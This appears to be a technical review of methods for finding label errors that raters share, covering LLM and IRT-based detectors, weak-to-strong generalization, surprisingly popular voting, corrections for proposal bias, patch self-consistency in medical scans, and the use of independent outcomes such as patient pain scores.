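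Precision depends heavily on the share of labels that are wrong. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026), a language model checked the brand names on 500 Amazon listings with a precision of 82.7% and a recall of 84.0%. The published figures imply that about 244 of the 500 brands were wrong. If only 5% had been wrong and the model had kept the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision would have been about 21%.

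Most of the errors that this model missed involved unfamiliar publisher names, which it accepted as plausible. A much simpler rule, which flagged every listing whose title didn't contain the manufacturer's name, caught many of them. Because the model was shown the brand name it had to judge, it tended to accept that name when it lacked the relevant knowledge. A model asked to predict the label without seeing it, as Nahum and colleagues did, can't simply accept the label it is given.

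### Comparing stronger and weaker models

With many outside models, a detector can consider which models disagree with the recorded answer, as well as how many. Suppose half of the models choose the recorded answer to a question. If they are the stronger half, the question is probably just hard, but if they are the weaker half, the recorded answer is probably wrong.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this idea into a detector. They modelled the probability that a language model's answer matches the label as

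P(match) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the probability changes with ability. The probability approaches c for very weak models and d for very strong ones. For each item, Land and Bikel fitted the formula once with d = 1, which assumes the strongest models always match the label, and once with d = 0, which assumes they never do. They flagged the label if the second version fitted the answers better.

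The method was tested on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models released between 2023 and 2026. Some benchmarks contain questions with a factual answer, and others contain preference labels. Excluding items with no clear best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels were wrong. Ranking the labels by how many of the 114 models disagreed gave a precision of 73.5%, and counting only the ten strongest models gave 91.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving more weight to the strongest models. The method also needs many models. With only seven, precision among the top 100 labels fell from 98% to 71%.

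These precision figures are less certain than they look. People couldn't check 20,000 items, so Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 decide which labels were wrong, drawing on the judgements of several other strong models. The figures therefore mainly show that the detector agrees with strong models. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 barely changed the ranking, but Land and Bikel acknowledge that this doesn't rule out a bias that the models share.

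### What a pretrained model learns from wrong labels

When a pretrained model is fine-tuned on the suspect labels, what it learned in pretraining competes with what it learns from the labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues (2023) studied this by using a small language model in place of unreliable raters. The small model, or supervisor, labelled examples for a task and made many mistakes. The researchers then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those labels and tested its predictions against the correct labels.

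They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered a third of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied the supervisor perfectly would recover none of it.

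With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median recovery across 22 language tasks was about 25%. The student had corrected some of the supervisor's errors but copied others. In every task, students trained this way agreed with the supervisor about as often as the supervisor was right, or more often. Agreement above the supervisor's accuracy means that the student copied some errors. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, then even a student that matches every correct answer must have copied a third of the supervisor's errors.

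Burns and colleagues reduced the copying by adding a term to the training loss that reinforces the student's confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the same pair of models, median recovery rose to nearly 80%, mainly because the student imitated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

Larger students also copied fewer errors than smaller ones. This seems to conflict with the results on RVL-CDIP, where the most accurate classifier found the fewest wrong labels. The results probably differ because one kind of error is easier to learn than the other. A small language model's mistakes may follow no pattern that a larger model can easily recognise, whereas a human habit such as choosing the longer answer is simple to imitate.

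A smaller experiment by the same researchers supports this explanation. They trained simple student classifiers on the internal features of large models, using three sets of labels. The errors in the first set came from a supervisor that used only part of the student's features, so the student could reproduce them exactly. The errors in the second set were random, and the third set mixed the two kinds. Students recovered more of the gap when the errors were harder to imitate, so the result didn't depend only on the supervisor's accuracy. The confidence term could still help when the errors were easy to imitate.

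Errors that raters share are easy for a model to imitate. Burns and colleagues also warn that their main experiments may be too optimistic about human supervision. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may be much better at predicting human mistakes than a smaller model's mistakes.

### When to stop training

The amount of training also matters. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best point would have raised recovery by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and about 5 points on preference labels for ChatGPT. But finding that point required correct labels. On the language tasks, choosing when to stop by agreement with the supervisor's labels recovered 10 points less than using correct labels.

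Later theory also supports stopping training early. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a simplified image classifier and found that, with plenty of data, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can get worse if training continues. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also recommends avoiding excessive training. But stopping early doesn't remove the bias. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its mathematical framework, a model trained briefly on biased labels doesn't converge to the right answer as the amount of data grows.

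*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers supervisors with systematic biases and proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. This should help if the student is more confident when it is right. But it could make a shared error worse, because a student that has learned the raters' mistake will be confident in that mistake too.

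### Fine-tuning on human errors

Two experiments with human labels suggest that pretrained models learn the errors raters share. Chong and colleagues found that their detector did worse on the crowd's majority errors than on individual workers' mistakes. They conclude that pretrained models drift quickly towards systematic errors in their training labels.

Nahum and colleagues also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a smaller pretrained model, on the original labels of their four datasets. It ranked second among nine models when scored against those labels, with an AUC of 0.84, but eighth when scored against the corrected labels, with an AUC of 0.80. GPT-4 rose from third to first, and its AUC rose from 0.81 to 0.93. The comparison is biased against DeBERTa, because the researchers could correct a label only if GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had disputed it.

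Too many of the original labels were "inconsistent", and DeBERTa had learned the same bias. Where the original labels were right, 36% of the texts were consistent with their source, and DeBERTa classified 35% as consistent. Where the original labels were wrong, 58% were consistent, but DeBERTa still classified only 36% as consistent.

Developers can combine the two approaches by using zero-shot models to clean the labels before fine-tuning. When Nahum and colleagues removed or reversed the labels that the language models disputed most confidently, the fine-tuned models' AUC improved by up to 4%. Changing randomly chosen labels in the same ways didn't produce this gain. But the test labels included corrections to errors that the same language models had flagged, so the improvement may be partly circular.

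A fine-tuned model may still contain information that its answers don't reflect. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned student models on a supervisor's labels, then froze them and trained a linear classifier on their internal features using correct labels. This classifier averaged 78% accuracy on a subset of the language tasks, compared with 72% without the earlier fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on the supervisor's imperfect labels had therefore made the right answers easier to extract, but extracting them still required some correct labels, which play a role similar to the reference sets that help detect a suspected bias with influence scores.

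### When the model doesn't know the categories

A zero-shot model may understand a task in general but not the way a particular dataset divides up its items. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* reports that image models used without training on the dataset agreed with only 43.7% to 56.3% of the original labels, averaged over the 16 categories. Label errors can explain only a small part of the disagreement.

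At that level of agreement, flagging every disagreement would work poorly. The categories are nearly equal in size, so these models' predictions would differ from roughly 17,500 to 22,500 of the 40,000 test labels. Only 4,719 labels were wrong or doubtful. Even if the models flagged all 4,719, precision would be 21% to 27%, compared with 40% to 57% for confident learning. Flagging only the most confident disagreements might do better, provided the models' confidence reflected their accuracy on these categories.

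Better general knowledge wouldn't completely solve the problem, because a model can't work out from its knowledge of cheques that the auditors counted them as "budget" pages instead of invoices. Developers can put such rules in the model's instructions, but they have to write them down first. Without the auditors' criteria, a zero-shot model would have had to guess what each category name was meant to cover.

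### When the model makes the raters' mistake

An outside model can also share the raters' error without having seen their labels. Language models learn from human writing, and developers often train them further on human preferences. Land and Bikel cite earlier research showing that both people and language models give too little weight to facts and too much to surface features when they compare answers.

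RM-Bench, one of the benchmarks Land and Bikel examined, shows how this could mislead a detector. Its chat questions pair a sound answer, labeled "better", with a version that contains planted factual errors. In some pairs, the sound answer is concise and the flawed one is detailed. Land and Bikel's method flagged 32% of the labels in the hard set of chat questions, but only 15% in the easy set and 13% in the normal set. They attribute many of the RM-Bench flags to these differences in style, and argue that the sound answer's lack of detail can outweigh the planted error in the other.

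That may be correct if the criterion is overall helpfulness, but if it is factual accuracy, the short answer is better and the flag is a false alarm. The models favor the detailed answer in both cases, so their answers can't show which criterion applies. GPT-5.4 can't settle this either, because it may favor detail as much as the others do.

When a shared preference for the longer answer leads raters and models to the same wrong choice, the models' answers match the wrong label. Before fitting their formula, Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items on which every language model except the reward models gave the same answer. In most of these, the answer matched the label. Many were probably easy questions, but the removed items would also include any wrong label that all these models matched.

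Separately trained models can still make the same mistakes. Land and Bikel compared which labels each model matched and missed, and selected the 114 models so that no pair had a correlation of 0.8 or more. The highest remaining correlation was 0.78. Models that match the labels on the same easy questions also have correlated results, so the figure doesn't measure shared errors alone. But Land and Bikel warn that overlapping training data and similar training methods make the 114 equivalent to fewer independent models.

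More capable models can even make the problem harder to see. On some questions, weak models choose almost at random while strong models converge on the same plausible wrong answer. A wrong label would produce the same pattern, so the detector flags the correct label. Land and Bikel therefore recommend that people review the flags rather than treat them as corrections.

Sometimes the outside model has effectively seen the labels. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the preference labels that the detector flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for other reward models. Its developers trained it on 40 million comparisons from public datasets, which may have included the same examples or others made in the same way. They haven't released the training data, so Land and Bikel couldn't confirm this. As Nahum and colleagues point out, a model that has memorised a dataset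 is more likely to repeat its errors than to find them.

### How to test for independence

To show that an outside model's errors are independent of the raters' errors, researchers need items with true labels from another source. They can then check whether the model is wrong more often on the items that the raters got wrong. High overall accuracy doesn't show independence, because shared errors may affect only a small part of the data.

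The results from *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* allow a comparison of this kind, with the simple rule about product titles in place of human raters. Of the 500 listings, the language model got 82 wrong and the rule got 189 wrong. Although the two methods are very different, both were wrong on 43 listings, more than the 31 or so we would expect if their errors were independent. The language model was wrong on 23% of the listings that the rule got wrong, but on only 13% of those that the rule got right.

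Errors can overlap because some items are hard for everyone. To test for a particular bias, researchers could keep the difficulty constant and vary only the feature that misleads raters. For length bias, they could write each pair of answers in two versions, one with a factual mistake in the longer answer and one with the same mistake in the shorter. A model without the bias would choose the correct answer equally often in both versions. A model that was right 90% of the time when the correct answer was longer, but 40% when it was shorter, would have an average accuracy of 65% and a strong length bias.

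The most direct evidence would come from items on which the raters were unanimous and wrong. Nahum and colleagues found some candidates when they asked three crowd workers to judge each of 400 examples from their datasets. Of the examples that all three called consistent, 37.9% had "inconsistent" as both their original and corrected label. If a language model were as accurate on these examples as on similar ones that the workers judged correctly, that would be strong evidence that it doesn't share the workers' tendency to overlook inconsistencies.

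## What other information can expose a shared error?

Four kinds of information can expose some shared errors: raters' predictions of one another's answers, records of what raters saw while they worked, the labels of near-identical items, and outcomes that someone else recorded. Group labels and reference sets help mainly when someone already suspects a bias, and an outside model may make the same mistake as the raters. The first four avoid some of those problems, but each one fails if the error affects it too.

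### Raters' predictions of other raters' answers

People who make a common mistake usually expect others to agree with them, while people who know the right answer may expect to be outvoted. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses this difference to correct majority votes. Each rater answers a question and also predicts what percentage of the other raters will give each answer. The method then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that gets more votes than the raters predicted on average.

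Suppose raters are asked whether the longer of two answers is more accurate, and 65% say yes, but on average they predicted that 75% would. "No" gets 35% of the votes, more than the predicted 25%, so the rule picks "no" even though most raters said yes.

Prelec and colleagues give the example of the claim that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people in their experiment wrongly accepted it, probably because Philadelphia is large and historic. They expected almost everyone to agree. Those who rejected the claim probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be in the minority. Both groups therefore predicted many "yes" votes, and "no" got more votes than they predicted.

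For questions with two possible answers, Prelec and colleagues prove that raters will, on average, underestimate the share of votes for the correct answer unless everyone votes for it. The theorem assumes a very large number of raters whose evidence is independent once the truth is known. It also assumes that raters know how people would vote if each answer were correct, and that they combine that knowledge with their own evidence by Bayes' rule.

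The proof starts from the fact that an answer gets a larger share of the votes when it is correct than when it is wrong, because votes depend on evidence about the truth. Raters don't know whether the answer is correct, so each predicts a share between these two values. The correct answer's actual share is the higher value, so it exceeds the average prediction.

For example, suppose that 87% of raters choose the longer answer when it is better, 65% choose it when it is worse, and the two cases are equally common. A rater who chooses the longer answer should be about 57% sure that it is better, and should predict that 0.57 × 87% + 0.43 × 65%, or about 78%, of raters will choose it. A rater who chooses the shorter answer should predict about 71%. If the shorter answer is better, the average prediction for the longer one is about 75% and its actual share is 65%. If the longer answer is better,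 the average prediction for it is about 77% and its actual share is 87%. The rule picks the better answer in both cases, although the majority always chooses the longer one.

Asking raters how confident they are can't replace these predictions. Prelec and colleagues show this with simplified versions of two questions, one about Philadelphia and one about Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina. The raters in the table are ideal reasoners, and the averages in the fourth row follow from the individual predictions in the example:

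| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the "yes" share | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical for both questions, so no method that uses only those can get both right. Prelec and colleagues prove more generally that any answer could be correct, whatever the votes and confidence levels are. The earlier argument about two datasets with the same observed labels is similar. Raters' predictions of how other people will vote distinguish the two questions because they reflect what raters know about how others go wrong.

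With more than two possible answers, several can get more votes than predicted, so Prelec and colleagues weight the votes by a ratio of predictions instead. Their proof for this case also assumes that people who choose an answer think it more probable than everyone else does. Rankings are harder still, because the original rule would require each rater to predict the share of votes for every possible order, and five items have 120 orders. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) develops a version that works with partial votes and predictions.

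### How well the rule works

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and artwork prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 items for which raters also gave their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence.

The artwork test is the closest of these to a shared bias in labels. Both art professionals and students tended to price works too low, and majority voting made the bias worse. The average professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%, which removed the bias without anyone having to identify it.

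The rule cut errors by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge, even though the researchers had chosen the general knowledge questions so that the majority would be wrong about half the time. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who often label datasets, answered those questions. Their average prediction was close to an even split (between 40% and 60%) on 81% of the questions, compared with 22% of items in the other experiments. Such predictions give the rule little chance to overturn a majority. In the example with the longer answer, the rule would pick the majority's answer if more than 40% of the raters guessed 50%.

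The state-capital questions may also have suited the rule unusually well. Every statement named the largest city in the state, and people who know the right answer are likely to realise that others mistake that city for the capital. Raters who spot a factual mistake in a long answer may not realise that other raters tend to miss it. Prelec and colleagues didn't test the rule on such errors.

The rule can correct a shared error only if an informed minority votes against it. If every rater chooses the longer answer, the average prediction can't exceed that answer's 100% share of the votes, so the rule can't overturn the label. Careless dissent doesn't help either. Suppose that 90% of raters choose the longer answer whether or not it is better, and the other 10% click the wrong button. Raters who knew this would predict 90%, which would match the vote, and chance would decide the result. Prelec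 and colleagues also acknowledge that when the available evidence is misleading, the answer that fits it best may be wrong.

*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the rule also assumes honest raters. Someone who wanted a particular answer to win could predict that few people would choose it. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying raters for accurate predictions and for surprisingly popular answers.

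### A record of what raters saw

Raters can also share a mistake because they all saw the same misleading prompt. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, annotators were shown a box around an object and asked whether it belonged to a proposed class, such as "car". They could accept the proposal, choose another class or say that they couldn't tell. At least 11 annotators judged each object, and the share who chose each class became that class's probability. People tend to accept a plausible proposal when they are unsure, which makes the proposed class look more certain than it is.

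The researchers corrected for this with a method called CleverLabel. Let B be the share of annotators who would choose the proposed class on their own judgement, and suppose that a fraction δ of the others accept it anyway. The share who accept it is then

A = B + (1 − B)δ

which gives the correction

B = (A − δ) / (1 − δ)

A moderate tendency to accept proposals can make the majority label wrong even when most annotators would not have made the error on their own. Suppose the proposed class is wrong, 30% of annotators would have chosen it anyway, and δ is 0.4. The proposal raises the expected share who choose it to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 58%. If 11 annotators decide independently, the chance that most of them choose the wrong class rises from 8% to 71%.

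The correction reverses some of these labels. If 7 of the 11 annotators accept the proposal, A is 64% and B is 39%, so the class loses its majority. If 8 accept it, B is 55% and the wrong label stays. In this example, the correction would reduce the chance of a wrong majority from 71% to 25%. If all 11 accept it, A and B are both 100% whatever the value of δ, so this correction also fails to reverse a unanimous mistake.

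### Estimating the effect of a proposal

To estimate the bias, the researchers had 11 other annotators label a random sample of 1,000 objects from each dataset without seeing a proposal. For COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, they took a separate sample for each broad category, such as animals or kitchen objects. They also shuffled the classes so that annotators wouldn't get used to giving the same answer. These labels took about twice as long to collect, so the researchers didn't use this procedure for every object.

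The table shows the average probability of the proposed class. Pascal VOC is another collection of everyday photographs, and Cityscapes and KITTI contain street scenes:

| Objects | Without a proposal | With a proposal | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, kitchen objects | 73.4% | 90.2% | 80.6% |
| COCO, accessories | 77.2% | 91.4% | 84.5% |
| Pascal VOC | 84.5% | 91.5% | 87.7% |
| Cityscapes | 82.7% | 88.8% | 88.2% |
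| KITTI | 88.6% | 86.8% | 87.1% |

The proposal had a large effect on kitchen objects but no clear effect in KITTI, so a developer can't assume that a bias measured on one dataset applies to another.

To choose the correction for each sample, the researchers tried 371 settings on half of it and kept the one that moved the labels closest to those collected without a proposal. For kitchen objects and Pascal VOC, the best choice was a simpler correction that multiplies the share of the proposed class by a fixed factor and rescales the shares to sum to 100%. With the factor of 0.5 that they used for Pascal VOC, a share of 60% becomes 43%. For KITTI, the best value of δ was zero.

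In some settings, the correction is not applied when the proposed class has too few votes, such as below 50% in Cityscapes. Below that level, most annotators did not accept the proposal, so their votes probably reflect real doubt about the object. Lowering the share further could overcorrect it.

Correction worked better on averages than on individual objects. For kitchen objects and Pascal VOC, it removed more than half of the average gap between labels with and without a proposal. But the distance between the two sets of votes for the same object fell by only 9% for kitchen objects and 7% for Pascal VOC. These results may slightly overstate the improvement, because they include the objects used to choose the settings. The researchers didn't measure how many wrong labels the correction fixed.

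This approach assumes that the labels collected without a proposal are a good standard, so it can reveal only the effect of the proposal. If annotators call a certain kind of van a car whether or not they see a proposal, both sets of labels will contain the mistake. A similar comparison could measure other effects of presentation, such as which of two answers appears first, but only if the developer recorded how the task presented items or can vary it.

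### The labels of near-identical items

Some detectors that Klie and colleagues describe look for repeated words with inconsistent labels. Zhu and Xu (2026) apply the same idea to medical images in *Decoupled Single-Mask Annotation Noise Detection via Cross-Sectional Patch Self-Consistency*. They used 1,000 heart scans in which experts had marked the coronary arteries. Each scan had only one marked area, called a mask, so the researchers couldn't look for disagreement between annotators.

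Arteries are tubes, so small cross-sections of them often look alike, even in different patients. The method works in four steps:

1. It cuts about 3 million small image patches at right angles to the arteries, each with its part of the mask.
2. For each patch, it finds the others that look almost identical, and measures how much each pair's masks differ.
3. It compares that difference with the usual difference for pairs of images that are equally similar. The score for a pair is r = (μ − d) / σ, where d is the difference between the masks, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for such pairs.
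4. It gives each patch the median of its scores with all its neighbours.

Suppose that the masks of equally similar patches differ by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A pair whose masks differ by 0.40 then scores (0.10 − 0.40) / 0.05 = −6. That score alone doesn't show which of the two masks is wrong. But if a patch has a median score of −6 across its neighbours, it is probably mislabelled, because its mask disagrees strongly with most of theirs. A reviewer can then compare the patch with its neighbours to check whether its mask is wrong.

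Zhu and Xu found that extreme scores, below −3, were more common for arteries that ran diagonally to the scanner's axes, rising from 0.44% of patches for arteries aligned with an axis to 2.24% for the most diagonal ones. They attribute this to the annotators' software, which shows a scan as a series of flat slices. An artery that crosses a slice at a right angle appears as a circle, but a diagonal one appears as a long ellipse with blurred edges, which is harder to outline. Extreme scores were also more common for very thin arteries.

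The check could find a problem with diagonal arteries that nobody had suspected, because the patches cut across every artery at a right angle, whatever its direction. A diagonal artery and a straight one can therefore look the same in the patches, although they looked different to the annotator. If the researchers had compared the original slices, they would have matched ellipses mostly with other ellipses, which annotators may have outlined in the same wrong way.

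The check misses an error that affects all similar items in the same way, because their masks all agree. If the error affects most of them, the few correct masks look suspicious instead, as the few correct labels did with confident learning.

The evidence that the flagged masks are wrong is also limited. Zhu and Xu show examples of near-identical images with very different masks, but they didn't check the flags against corrected masks. Even among the most diagonal arteries, about 98% of patches had no extreme score. The study therefore shows that inconsistent masks were more common among those arteries, but it doesn't show that most annotators made the same mistake.

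Zhu and Xu also trained a model that gave less weight to suspicious regions. Its overlap with the experts' masks rose from 0.801 to 0.815 when measured along the arteries, but only from 0.812 to 0.814 over whole scans. The test masks came from the same dataset, so they may contain some of the same errors.

The method also misses errors when it can't find a close match. Two patches that differ only in rotation or brightness may not count as similar. Comparing more versions of each patch would recover some of these matches but take more computing time. The search through 3 million patches took about six hours on one graphics card, and scoring a scan afterwards took less than a minute.

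### Outcomes that someone else recorded

An outcome can test labels without relying on any rater's judgement of the item. For example, radiologists grade the severity of osteoarthritis, a joint disease, by looking for certain features on knee X-rays. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may have causes outside the knee, such as stress, or the X-rays may show damage that the grades leave out. A detector that used only the X-rays and their grades couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

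To separate them, researchers trained a neural network to predict the patients' own pain scores from the X-rays, without using the radiologists' grades. They trained it on 25,049 images from 2,877 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, then tested it on 1,295 other people. On average, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than those of other patients. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with the same grade and 6.1 points among patients with the same predicted pain, so the grades accounted for only 9% of it and the network's predictions for 43%.

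This is good evidence that the X-rays contain information about pain that the grades omit. The researchers also checked whether the network had merely learned to recognise a patient's race or income. Its predictions were still related to pain within each group, and they were better predictors of pain than the grades. When the researchers trained the network without any Black patients, its predictions explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for diverse training sets of the same size.

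But the experiment doesn't show that radiologists graded any X-ray incorrectly. They may have applied the scale perfectly and still missed important damage because the scale doesn't include it. Doctors developed the scale decades ago in white British populations, and it may not describe other patients as well. In that case, the grades correctly record what the scale measures but leave out some of what makes a knee hurt. The researchers couldn't say which features the network had used, so they couldn't tell radiologists what to look for.

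Pain is also a poor test of any single grade. The network's predictions explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades. Many people have pain with little visible damage, or severe damage without pain, so a low grade on a painful knee isn't necessarily a labelling error. We also don't know what causes the 57% of the racial gap in pain that the predictions left unexplained. It could come from outside the knee, or from damage that the X-rays don't show or the network didn't learn to recognise.

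### When a model predicts the outcome for the wrong reason

A network can also predict an outcome from features that have nothing to do with its cause. Medical Independent (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained networks to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided refried beans or beer. A knee X-ray shouldn't reveal either habit, but the AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, where 0.5 is chance. The networks may have relied on differences between X-ray machines. According to Healthcare in Europe, a network could also learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken.

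The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays your knees show if you drink beer*, and the pain experiment used the same collection. The results on beans and beer show that accurate predictions alone can't establish that the raters missed something real. If patients at one clinic reported more pain and its machine produced slightly darker images, a network could predict pain from the darkness. These results don't refute the pain experiment, though, because its researchers found no evidence that their network relied on image artefacts or on features specific to one clinic.

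An outcome that settles the true label can expose an individual error. In Prelec and colleagues' experiment with skin lesions, doctors had taken a biopsy of every lesion, so the researchers knew which were malignant. If all the dermatologists had called a malignant lesion benign, its biopsy would have exposed the mistake.

In ordinary medical records, however, such outcomes may be missing for the very cases that raters misjudge. Suppose that dermatologists mistake one kind of cancer for a harmless mole and biopsy only the lesions that worry them. The records will then contain no biopsies of the cancers they all dismissed. A developer could avoid this by obtaining outcomes for a random sample of items, regardless of how the raters judged them.

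### Choosing between the four signals

The signals differ in what they cost and in whether they can point to a particular label:

| Signal | Main cost | Must someone suspect the bias first? | What it can flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' predictions | Several raters per item and an extra question for each rater | No | Single labels |
| Record of what raters saw | A second set of labels for a sample, collected without the prompt | Yes, at least which part of the task to vary | A tendency, which can then adjust single labels |
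| Near-identical items | Mostly computing time, if the dataset has enough close matches | No, but the measure of similarity must ignore the feature that misled raters | Single labels, and patterns among them |
| Independent outcomes | Collecting the outcomes, which may take years | No, but someone must choose a relevant outcome | A tendency, or single labels if the outcome settles the true label |

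Comparing near-identical items would take little effort but would probably do little to expose a bias towards longer answers, because pairs that differ only in length are rare in an ordinary dataset. Someone would have to create them, as *JudgmentBench* did by lengthening the weaker legal documents. Raters' predictions would be worth collecting for this bias if several people already judge each pair and some of them check the facts.

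If the criterion is factual correctness, the most reliable check is to look up the facts for a random sample of pairs, including pairs on which all the raters agreed. This takes more work per pair than getting a model's prediction, but it can find mistakes that no rater noticed. In a sample of 200 pairs, a kind of error that affects 5% of the dataset would appear about ten times. That should be enough to reveal the pattern, but not to find the other wrong labels. Once developers know the pattern, they can build a reference set to search for the rest.
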